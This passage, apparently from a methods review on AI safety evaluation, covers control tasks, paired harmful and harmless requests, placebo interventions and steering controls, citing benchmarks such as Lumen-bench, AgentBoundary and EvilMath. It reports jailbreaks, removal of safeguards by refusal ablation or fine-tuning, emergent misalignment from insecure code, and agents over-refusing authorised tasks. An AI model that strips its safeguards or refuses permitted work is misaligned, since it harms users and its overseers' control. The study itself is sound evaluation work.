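| H4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 9.7 | none |
| C1 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 | none |
| C2 | −1.8 | 1.3 | 6.2 | none |
| C3 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 20.5 | H1 |
| C4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 | none |
| C5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 35.7 | H2 |
| C6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 26.2 | H3 |

Across all ten questions, the hazardous score falls by an average of 22.2 points and the harmless score by 16.4, which looks like a targeted effect of about 6 points. Across the three pairs, the scores fall by 26.4 and 27.4 points, so the false effect shrinks to about 1 point in the other direction. In a real set with hundreds of pairs, small mismatches like these would mostly cancel out.

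Matching removed H4, the hardest of the hazardous questions. The hardest questions may matter most for safety, so the evaluator should also report the score on the full hazardous set and say which range of difficulty the matched comparison covers.

Untreated models are also a limited guide, because a model damaged by unlearning may not behave like one that was always weaker. If disturbing the weights harms memory for rare facts more than it harms reasoning, scores on the two sets could rise together across untreated models but still fall by different amounts after unlearning. Placebo interventions can test for this.

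The sets also need similar precision. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score will usually land within about 10 points of that on 100 questions, and within about 3 points on 1,000. Adding questions of the same kind makes a fall in score easier to detect without changing its expected size. A small control set may therefore show "no significant change" after damage that a larger one would have revealed. *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks* still follows the Chapmans' rule, with measures calibrated in a pilot study.

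An older check that doesn't need item response theory is to multiply the variance of the untreated group's scores by their reliability and compare the results for the two tasks. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* did this for a verbal and a spatial memory task and got 33.36 and 49.25. The difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers treated the tasks as equally sensitive. But the second figure was almost 50% higher, and a study of 24 people could easily miss a real difference. The product is also only an indirect measure of discriminating power. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* used simulations to examine how closely the two are related.

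### Testing one question at a time

Examiners have long used a version of this comparison to find unfair questions. A question shows differential item functioning when people of the same ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In a safety evaluation, the groups are untreated and treated models. If an intervention only made a model weaker, the model should do as well on each question as an untreated model of the same reduced ability. If it does worse on a hazardous question, the intervention has had a more specific effect.

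The evaluator estimates ability from anchor items, which are questions that should not show the effect. The matched control questions can serve as anchor items. The evaluator then sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the two groups within each band, using a standard method called the Mantel-Haenszel test. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes this test alongside newer methods.

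Suppose that in one band, 12 of 20 untreated models and 3 of 10 treated models answer a hazardous question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 12 to 8 for the untreated models and 3 to 7 for the treated ones, so the odds ratio is 3.5. The test combines the results from all bands, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

Most evaluators have only one or two treated models, so they can't test individual questions this way, but they can still pool the questions. In the invented example, suppose the harmless questions show that the treated model's ability fell to 0. The formula then predicts a score of 34% across the four hazardous questions. If the model scores 20%, the intervention had a targeted effect of about 14 percentage points. This calculation can keep H4, but it relies on the formula being right for that question, which has no harmless partner.

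The method can also find spillover within a control task. If a treated model does much worse on a general-biology question about viral replication than on equally hard ones about plants, the viral question probably depends on knowledge the intervention removed and should not be an anchor. But evaluators should not discard every control question on which performance drops sharply, because that would hide real damage. They can choose the anchors using one treated model and then measure the effect on another.

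Questions that look equivalent often are not. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated test questions with the English versions. On average, 48.3% of the questions it tested from a set of school mathematics problems showed differential item functioning, as did 31.8% of those from MMLU. Across both tests, the average shift in difficulty was enough to change the chance of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points. Since translation alone can change a question this much, an evaluator shouldn't assume that two questions match because they look equally hard.

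All these methods assume that one overall ability explains most of a model's performance. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that under the two-parameter formula, a stronger model must have a better chance on every question. Its method adds a term for models that do unusually well or badly on particular questions. If the untreated models differ a lot in how good they are at biology relative to other subjects, scores on the matched sets will not rise together closely, and the evaluator needs controls nearer to the target.

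### Matching the format

Both sets should use the same answer type, similar question and answer lengths, the same tools and the same scorer. A mismatch in any of these can produce a false effect or hide a real one.

The effect of guessing is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier example, when ability fell from 1 to 0, the chance of answering the hazardous question correctly fell by 35.8 points. If that question had four options and the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, its chance would fall from 75.9% to 49.1%, or 26.8 points. On an equally hard harmless question with an open-ended answer, it would fall by the full 35.8 points. The intervention would seem to have lowered ability more in the harmless subject.

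Long answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. If the model can search the web for one set but not the other, the searches may make up for lost knowledge on that set alone. If only one set has a strict scorer, a change in style will look like a loss of ability on that set. Evaluators should run the untreated models in the final format, because changing the format can affect both difficulty and discrimination.

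### Telling odd wording from harmful wording

An evaluator can sometimes make a sensitive-looking question and its control from the same original. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Jailbreak Tax* with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, because they wanted questions that a model would refuse but whose answers were easy to check.

To build EvilMath, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each problem around one of eleven sensitive topics, such as drug trafficking or bomb-making, while keeping the numbers and the logic. A question about selling watermelons became one about selling vials of poison. If the model they planned to test did not refuse the new version, they tried another topic, up to five times.

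A model might get an EvilMath question wrong because the topic is harmful, because the wording is strange, or because the rewriting broke the problem. So the team reworded the questions again with odd but harmless things, such as mythical creatures, magic potions and rare gemstones, and called this set UnicornMath. They kept an EvilMath question only if the model answered the UnicornMath version correctly.

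Llama 3.1 405B answered 95.1% of the original problems correctly but 52.0% of the UnicornMath ones. Without UnicornMath, an evaluator who compared EvilMath with the original problems could have blamed the harmful topics for a drop of about 43 percentage points that also occurs when the problems are about unicorns. These figures don't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from that of broken problems.

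Filtering removes many of the broken problems but introduces a bias. If a model has an even chance of solving a UnicornMath problem, that problem will pass the filter half the time, and the model will then fail it half the time on the next run. The model's score on the filtered set will therefore drop below 100% even if nothing has changed. Evaluators should run the untreated model on the filtered questions again and use that second score as the baseline.

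An evaluator could test a safety intervention by giving the model all three versions before and after the intervention. If EvilMath scores fall and UnicornMath scores hold steady, the model is reacting to the harmful topic. This test suits refusal training and steering, and it resembles the use of paired harmful and harmless requests. It is of little use for checking whether unlearning worked, because a model needs no dangerous knowledge to add up vials of poison.

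### When no good match exists

If hazardous questions are so specialised that no harmless set matches them, the evaluator can still work out which way the mismatch biases the result. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* compared two attention tests in people with schizophrenia, who showed a specific deficit on the first and did relatively well on the second. The second test's main error measure had more than five times as much variance from real differences between people as the first test's. A general deficit should therefore have shown up more clearly on the second test, so the mismatch could not explain the result.

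The same reasoning applies to Zephyr, whose scores fell after unlearning from 65.9% to 31.7% on hazardous biology and from 98% to 47% on safe expert biology. Because the safe questions started out easier, uniform damage should have lowered scores on them less. If each set behaves like a single four-option question and both have the same discrimination, the drop on the hazardous questions predicts a score of about 81% on the safe ones. Uniform damage could explain the actual 47% only if the safe questions had about 1.8 times the discrimination of the hazardous ones, so the loss of harmless expert knowledge was probably real.

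Another option is to use a control with several levels of difficulty. Vision researchers vary how hard a stimulus is to see and compare whole performance curves, an approach that *Windows to the soul* recommends for separating specific deficits from general ones. For language models, competition mathematics problems already come graded by difficulty. Nikolić and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.1% on the easiest of the five levels of a standard set, 77.1% on the third and 44.5% on the hardest. An evaluator could measure how far the score at each level falls after an intervention, then estimate, after correcting for guessing, how far the score would fall on a control with the same starting score as the hazardous set.

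A stronger design applies the same method to a second, harmless subject. For example, one model might unlearn hazardous biology and another organic chemistry. If each model then does better than the other on the subject it did not unlearn, a difference in the overall amount of damage cannot explain both results, however different the two tests are. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

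The comparison has to be between models on the same test. Davies uses an argument of Shallice's to explain why it isn't enough for each model to do worse on its own subject than on the other. Scores on one test might barely change under mild damage but fall sharply under severe damage, while scores on the other fall steadily. A mildly damaged model would then do better on the first test and a severely damaged one on the second, even if the severely damaged model was worse at both.

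An evaluator can use a double dissociation to rule out uniform damage, but it doesn't prove that the model stores its hazardous knowledge in a separate place. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite problem. Both foods go through the same digestive system, and only a small part of the process differs.

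If training a second model costs too much and the direction of the mismatch is unclear, the evaluator should report the two changes separately, without subtracting one from the other, and use the control only as a warning sign. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* warns of the same problem in brain-stimulation experiments, where a control task may be less sensitive than the main one.

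## Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

Many safety interventions aim to change a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. For these interventions, the sensitive task is a harmful request, often given to an agent (a model that can act through software tools). If the model takes no harmful action, it may have recognised the harm and declined, but it may also refuse anything that looks risky or be unable to use the tools.

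In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models a set of office tools and asked them to do things like delete evidence before a court could request it. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never called a tool in 6,480 such trials each. On 110 trials of harmless tasks with the same tools, Gemini succeeded every time, GPT-5.4 87 times and Claude Haiku 61 times. On the harmful requests alone, the three models would have looked equally good.

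### What a harmless twin can show

A harmless twin is a legitimate request that needs the same tools and steps as a harmful one. Lumen-bench pairs a request to pay a bribe with a request to pay an authorised invoice. If a model pays the invoice but not the bribe, it can make payments, so inability is unlikely to be why it didn't pay the bribe.

Each pair has four possible outcomes. The counts below cover all 3,300 pairs of trials in Lumen-bench.

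| | Completed the harmless task | Did not complete the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| **Took no harmful action** | 2,462: able to act, but held back | 525: may refuse too much or be unable to use the tools |
| **Took the harmful action** | 271: able to act, and did | 42: harmful, but the failure on the harmless task needs explaining |

The models avoided harm in 2,987 pairs. In 525 of those, more than one in six, they hadn't shown that they could carry out even the legitimate version.

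### How Lumen-bench built and scored its pairs

The paired part of Lumen-bench has 11 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin. Each model received every request in five languages and under two sets of standing instructions, one of which told it to refuse unethical requests. That makes 110 harmful and 110 harmless trials per model, though each group contains much less information than 110 different tasks would.

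Models took the harmful action in 9.48% of all pairs, and in 9.92% of the pairs whose harmless task they completed. Bonás and colleagues had developed the scorer for the harmless tasks using earlier outputs from five of the models, so it might be better suited to those models. Excluding them leaves 2,750 pairs. The remaining models completed the harmless task in 2,323 of these, and took the harmful action in 11.24% of those 2,323. This rate is higher because the five excluded models had rarely taken the harmful action (10 times in the 410 pairs whose harmless task they completed).

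The 95% interval around that figure is wide, from 5.03% to 18.53%, because only four models (three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.3 70B) took 187 of the 261 harmful actions. A different choice of models could give a very different average. An evaluator testing an intervention should therefore compare the same model on the same pairs before and after the intervention.

A program checked whether the model had completed each harmless task by calling the right tool with the right details, such as the amount and both account numbers. Another language model judged whether the reply and tool calls carried out each harmful request. This judge can count a flawed tool call as harmful even if the program would reject a call with a similar flaw in a harmless task. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only 22 harmless tasks, took 18 harmful actions in pairs whose harmless task it had failed.

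The two halves also differ by more than a few words. If an evaluator removes only the most obviously harmful detail from a request, it may still look suspicious enough for a sensible model to refuse. Bonás and colleagues chose plainly legitimate tasks instead, so the halves may differ in difficulty as well as harmfulness.

Any scorer has to look at the tool calls. Across the full benchmark, the judge found that in 8.57% of cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words while its tool call carried out the harmful request.

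### Keeping only the pairs with a harmless success

Including only pairs in which the model completed the harmless task avoids counting its inability to do harm as safety. But an intervention can change which harmless tasks the model completes, in which case the rates before and after the intervention cover different requests.

Suppose a model completes all 100 harmless tasks in a paired set. It takes the harmful action in 5 of the 50 simple pairs and 20 of the 50 complicated ones. The table shows how two hypothetical interventions would change its results.

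| | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful actions | Harmful-action rate in completed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Model can no longer do complicated tasks | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Model refuses both requests in 40% of pairs | 60 | 15 | 25% |

When the model loses the ability to do complicated tasks, the rate falls from 25% to 10%, although the model is no more cautious about anything it can still do. The evaluator can correct for this by using only pairs whose harmless task succeeded both before and after the change. Those are the 50 simple pairs, and the model acts harmfully in 5 of them each time.

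When the model refuses more of everything, the rate stays at 25% even though the model takes ten fewer harmful actions. The unchanged rate correctly indicates that the model has become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it doesn't show that the model will do less harm. Evaluators should report all four outcomes so that readers can judge both. They should also run each harmless task several times, because a single failure may be due to chance.

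The same selection occurs when researchers measure helpfulness only on safe answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared OpenAI models trained to refuse with models trained to help as far as safety rules allow. They averaged helpfulness only over answers a grader marked safe. If one model answers more of the difficult prompts safely, more of those prompts count toward its average. They reported results for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts separately, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

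### From chat questions to agents

Early paired sets tested whether chat models refused too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as how to kill a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it complied with even the most unsafe requests.

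XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so it measures willingness rather than ability. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) added a measure of ability. It contains 110 harmful tasks for agents and a harmless rewrite of each on the same topic. For example, one harmful task is to find a passport forger and order a fake passport by email, and the harmless version is to find a consulate and report a lost passport by email.

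The harmless tasks served as a check on whether jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, also made the models less capable. Under a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 84.2% and 89.9%. The jailbreak seems to have reduced the models' ability only slightly, although the harmful scores leave out refused tasks, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

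Paired sets are now common in research on agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks where an agent should act with tasks where it should not. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 316 harmful-harmless pairs from three benchmarks, including AgentHarm.

A single harmless twin still can't distinguish a model that is too cautious from one that is incapable, because both fail the harmless task. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, deal with this by writing four versions of each task:

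- an openly harmful task
- a task that looks routine but includes the same forbidden action
- an ordinary harmless task
- a harmless task that looks risky but that the user is authorised to request

A model that fails the ordinary harmless task probably lacks the ability to do it. If it completes that task but not the risky-looking one, it is probably too cautious.

GPT-5.5 avoided harm on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. For SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, the figures were 78.7% and 4.6%. It handled only 2.6% of tasks correctly in all four versions, so it probably avoided harm mostly because it couldn't do the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking tasks, while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%. This suggests that most of the standard version's failures came from caution rather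 than inability. The uncensored version also avoided harm on fewer of the forbidden tasks, 66.4% compared with 97.4%.

Yang and colleagues also used the tasks to test safety interventions. One, GuardAgent, writes a program that checks an agent's tool calls. In their own method, a second model rewrites the agent's reasoning before each action. They tested that model before and after training it to do this. These are the results for GPT-5.5.

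| Addition to GPT-5.5 | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| Rewriting, untrained | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| Rewriting, trained | 57.8% | 99.5% |

GuardAgent had almost no room to improve safety here, and it made the agent complete fewer legitimate tasks. Untrained rewriting made the agent more likely to act on both legitimate and forbidden tasks. Only trained rewriting increased completion of legitimate tasks without reducing safety on the forbidden ones. However, the agent's safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so it must have become less safe on at least one of the other three. The training examples followed the same design as the test, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

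Gupta and Saha (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested activation steering on matched harmful and harmless requests. Steering models towards refusal almost eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or made the output worse. Without the harmless requests, the strongest steering would have looked best.

The reasons a model gives can also help distinguish caution from inability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed, so saying that a tool is missing doesn't count.

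### When answers make no sense

Fine-tuning can leave a model unable to give a coherent reply, and a safety judge may have no clear way to score the result. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Two of the tasks required answers of a single letter or word, and some models began to answer everything that way. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder.

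Llama Guard, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues used as their main judge, labelled many such replies unsafe even though they help nobody, and so treated a lack of capability as a lack of safety. Another judge could make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of capability as safety. Under the instructions for the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, any reply that doesn't directly help counts as non-compliance, so a stray letter is scored the same as a considered refusal.

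Such errors can make a safety method look better than it is. Ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions raised the Qwen 4B model's harmful-answer rate from 27.0% to 48.7%. With SafeLoRA, which restricts changes to the weights to preserve safety training, the rate was about 6% at the most accurate setting. But SafeLoRA also kept the model's answers more coherent, so some of the difference may come from giving Llama Guard readable text.

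Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should tie safety measurements to a capability goal. Fine-tuning has many settings, and in practice people choose the values that work best on the task they care about. Results for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics show why this matters.

| Version of the model | Mathematics correct | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
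| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest setting | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate setting | 67.8% | 3.2% |

SafeLoRA's safest setting loses most of the improvement in mathematics that fine-tuning was meant to produce, while its most accurate setting keeps nearly all of it and still halves the harmful answers. But when the same model was fine-tuned to answer science questions, SafeLoRA's most accurate setting was less accurate and more harmful than ordinary fine-tuning.

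They also recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable another language model finds the text. High perplexity may mean the answers are garbled. Pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one is a more direct check. If a model answers "C" both to a harmful request and to a harmless question that needs a full reply, its answer to the harmful request is not evidence of caution.

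### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

Some evaluators combine what a model knows and what it is willing to do into one number. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this at the research organisation FAR.AI for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × rate of compliance with harmful requests

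The safety gap is how much this figure rises when the model's safeguards are removed. For biology, accuracy came from WMDP and compliance came from 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. The two methods of removing safeguards were fine-tuning the model on compliant answers and refusal ablation, which edits the weights to suppress an internal direction associated with refusing.

Removing the safeguards from Llama 3 models hardly changed their accuracy but raised their compliance from under 5% in most cases to as much as 95%. The gap between the original and modified models was wider for larger models, because they know more. Testing only the original models would not have shown this, since most of them scored below 0.05 regardless of size.

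The product of accuracy and compliance doesn't show how much each contributed to the score. A model with 80% accuracy and 30% compliance scores 0.24, and so does one with 30% accuracy and 80% compliance. The first model has the knowledge but usually refuses, so it could become much more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. The second model's answers are only slightly more accurate than guesses.

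Guessing on WMDP also inflates the figure. A model that knows nothing and complies with every request scores 0.25, while most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05. Correcting for guessing would not overturn the finding about model size. The smallest Llama model had an accuracy of about 55% and the largest about 85%, or about 40% and 80% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. At equal compliance, the correction would therefore widen the difference between them.

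Multiplying the two rates also assumes that whether a model complies with a question is independent of whether it knows the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the harmful questions and complies with half. The product is 25%, but the true share of harmful questions it answers correctly could be anything from zero, if it complies only when it doesn't know the answer, to 50%, if it complies only when it does. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP.

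Measuring both parts on the same questions would remove the need for this assumption. FAR.AI's shorter announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), describes compliance questions made by rewording WMDP items, which would allow this. But according to the full paper, a language model generated new questions from a list of topics.

The product also leaves out answer quality. On harmless trivia questions, models whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning typically gave answers that a judge rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model's. Refusal ablation caused almost no loss of quality. Multiple-choice accuracy barely reflected this difference, so the two methods can produce similar safety gaps even though one leaves the model noticeably worse at writing answers. Evaluators who use the product should therefore report accuracy, compliance and answer quality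 alongside it.

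## Placebo interventions and ablations

Control tasks can show that an intervention lowered scores on dangerous questions more than on harmless ones, but not that the intended part of the intervention caused the difference. Suppose an evaluator trains a model to forget hazardous biology, and its hazardous-biology score falls while its other scores mostly hold up. The hazardous texts used in the training may have caused the difference, but perhaps any fine-tuning of that strength damages a model's memory for rare facts first, and the hazardous questions happen to be about rare facts.

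We can tell these explanations apart with a placebo intervention, such as making a fresh copy of the model unlearn cooking texts. This table continues the invented example, with scores in per cent correct.

| | Hazardous biology | General biology | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| After unlearning hazardous texts | 42 | 64 | 75 |
| After unlearning cooking texts | 55 | 65 | 75 |

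The real intervention lowers the hazardous score by 18 points. The placebo, unlearning cooking, lowers it by 5, so the choice of hazardous texts accounts for the other 13. The general biology score falls by 6 points after the real intervention and by 5 after the placebo, so nearly all of that fall is shared damage rather than spillover.

Both treated models answer the same hazardous questions, so this comparison doesn't need equally difficult harmless questions. The two interventions must disturb the model equally, though, and the comparison assumes that the disturbance does the same damage whichever texts cause it.

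### Matching the dose

The dose is how strongly an intervention disturbs the model. The easiest way to match doses is to use the same number of training steps or, for steering, vectors of the same length, but neither guarantees an equal disturbance. For example, unlearning cooking may change a model more than unlearning pathogens does, because recipes are much more common in its training text.

A more direct measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and modified models' predictions on unrelated text. It is zero if both models give every possible next word the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, explain why steering studies should match this quantity instead of vector length. For a small push of size c in direction v,

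KL ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv)

where v has length 1 and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for the real vector and 1 for a random one. At equal length, the random vector disturbs the predictions only a quarter as much, so it has to be twice as long to give the same dose. A placebo of equal length would be too weak, and the real vector could look special just because the model is more sensitive in that direction.

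The same approach works for fine-tuning:

1. Choose neutral text that has nothing to do with the sensitive subject.
2. Measure how far the real intervention shifts the model's predictions on that text.
3. Adjust the placebo's vector length, number of steps or learning rate until it causes a similar shift. Luo and colleagues accepted values between 0.09 and 0.11.
4. Fix the settings, then run the sensitive and control tasks.

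The evaluator shouldn't look at the sensitive score during the third step, because it would be easy for them to stop at a setting that gives a convenient answer. If the neutral text contains a lot of biology, the intended effect of the real intervention will count as part of the dose, and the placebo will be too strong.

### Placebos for different interventions

| Intervention | Possible placebo | Remaining difference |
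|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove the same amount of text at random | The model keeps most of its technical documents |
| Unlearning | Run the same procedure on harmless texts | The model may know the harmless subject better |
| Refusal training | Fine-tune for the same number of steps on helpful answers to harmless questions | The answers are longer and less repetitive than refusals |
| Steering | Add a random vector at the same dose | Random vectors may affect the model differently from any vector built from real text |

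When researchers add text to bring the filtered data back to its original size, a model trained with randomly chosen text removed is effectively a second ordinary model. Comparing the two ordinary models is still useful because it shows how much scores vary between training runs, which matters for an effect as small as the one in Anthropic's filtering study. A stricter placebo would remove the same amount of technical writing on an unrelated subject such as astronomy. If the hazardous-biology score still fell, the cause might be that the model had less practice with technical text in general.

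### Secure code and code for teaching

The best-known control datasets for fine-tuning come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. These experiments make models worse instead of safer, but they need the same controls as safety experiments. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

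Fine-tuning on code might have caused this whether or not the code was flawed, or the flawed code might have caused it regardless of what the user had asked for. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes the two control datasets that test these possibilities.

| Training data | User's request | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary help with code | Code with security flaws, and no warning |
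| Secure code | Ordinary help with code | Code without the flaws |
| Insecure code for teaching | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson | The same flawed code |

Neither control dataset made the original models broadly misaligned. This suggested that the cause was the combination of flawed code and a user who hadn't asked for it.

Later studies use the secure-code data in the same way. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares an untreated model with models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code, in each of four model families, using the same training recipe for both kinds of code. Comparing the untreated and secure-code models gives the effect of fine-tuning on code at all, and the further difference between the secure-code and insecure-code models is due to the flaws in the code.

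*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 open models on both insecure and secure code, and only two became consistently misaligned. Models that were better aligned at the start declined more after insecure-code training, but the paper acknowledges that they may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. The secure-code models could help test this. If the models that started out better aligned also decline more after secure-code training, the security flaws in the code aren't the reason for their larger decline.

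The teaching data has turned out to be a less reliable control. Nadaf tested it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version. The flaws did at least as much harm when the user had asked for them, but someone who compared only the original and insecure-code models would have attributed the misalignment to the flaws being unrequested.

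Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the standard questions can also miss the effect of the teaching data. GPT-4.1 trained on this data showed significant misalignment when prompts contained cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. An evaluator should therefore test the placebo with the same variety of prompts as the real intervention, including prompts that resemble the placebo's training data.

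Because the teaching data keeps the flawed code and changes only the request, it is closer to an ablation than to a placebo.

### Removing one component at a time

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used an ablation to test whether the format of training data matters, changing the format but keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice, and insecure code into a conversation in which the model recommends that code.

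Changing the format of the examples reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Misalignment fell both when advice was rewritten as code and when code was rewritten as advice, so part of the drop might come from the rewriting itself rather than the change in format, perhaps because the new examples are less natural. A placebo that rewrites the examples but keeps their format could test this.

Removing a component can also reduce how much an intervention changes the model overall. If the evaluator runs an unlearning method without the texts to be forgotten, the model may keep its high score on hazardous knowledge simply because it barely changed. Replacing those texts with harmless ones is a better test of whether the hazardous content matters.

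Nadaf removed a small group of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Nadaf had found these directions by comparing the activations under instructions that described the speaker as reckless with those under instructions that described the same speaker as careful. Without this ablation, 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, and with it none were. As a placebo, Nadaf removed the same number of random directions, which changed nothing.

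The two ablations probably differed greatly in strength, though. The activations have 5,120 dimensions, and a few random directions are likely to carry little of the model's computation, whereas Nadaf chose the real ones because the model uses them. The real ablation also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, so it may have prevented misalignment by making that data hard to learn from.

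Ablating components one at a time can mislead when two of them do the same job. Suppose a model has both refusal training and a filter on its answers, and an evaluator measures how often attacks succeed.

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| **No refusal training** | 80% | 20% |
| **Refusal training** | 25% | 18% |

The refusal training and the filter each cut the success rate by at least 55 points when used alone. But removing the refusal training from the full defence raises the rate by only 2 points, and removing the filter instead raises it by 7, so both seem to do little when the evaluator tests only these removals. The evaluator has to test all four combinations to see this overlap. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, so researchers usually test only the pairs that might overlap.

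### Steering vectors against matched placebos

Placebos are easy to run for steering because an evaluator can try hundreds of vectors without training anything. Raj (2026) took advantage of this in *How Far Can You Steer?*, a study of contrastive activation addition, which is a common way to build a steering vector. The method takes pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations. It then adds a multiple of that average to the model's activations as the model writes.

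The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj steered each behaviour up and down. For each combination, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect, then looked for the steering strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three benchmarks by more than a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (predicting how everyday events continue). Raj calls the resulting trade-off a behaviour–capability frontier.

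This produced 109 steering settings. In each one, Raj compared the real vector with 20 placebos of each of three types. The last column shows how often the real vector did better than the 97.5th percentile of the placebos.

| Placebo | How Raj built it | Real vector clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Same vector size | A random direction with the same length | 96% of settings |
| Shuffled labels | The same pairs of answers, with a coin toss for each pair deciding which answer counts as showing the behaviour | 73% |
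| Same disturbance | A random direction scaled to cause the same KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours | 84% |

On questions with two possible answers, the real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The average shift was about zero for each of the three types of placebo, so the size of the push and the general disturbance can't explain the average effect of the real vectors.

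Placebos can have large individual effects and still average to zero, because a vector built from shuffled labels is as likely to push the model away from a behaviour as towards it. Averaging over steering up and steering down can also cancel effects. If every disturbance made a model more sycophantic, that would count as a gain when Raj steered sycophancy up and as a loss when Raj steered it down.

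The last column of the table is more informative for this reason. In 27% of settings, at least one of the 20 label-shuffled vectors did as well as the real one. For Llama 3.1, the figure was 47%. Raj treats these comparisons as descriptive because 20 placebos are too few to estimate the 97.5th percentile accurately.

### Benchmarks used for tuning

Raj then froze the settings and tested each one on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and kept losses on all three benchmarks within the limit, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

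| Budget | Settings tested | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget. One reason is that choosing the strongest setting that passes a test favours settings that passed partly by luck. A benchmark used to choose settings is no longer an independent control, because the evaluator has already rejected the settings that did badly on it.

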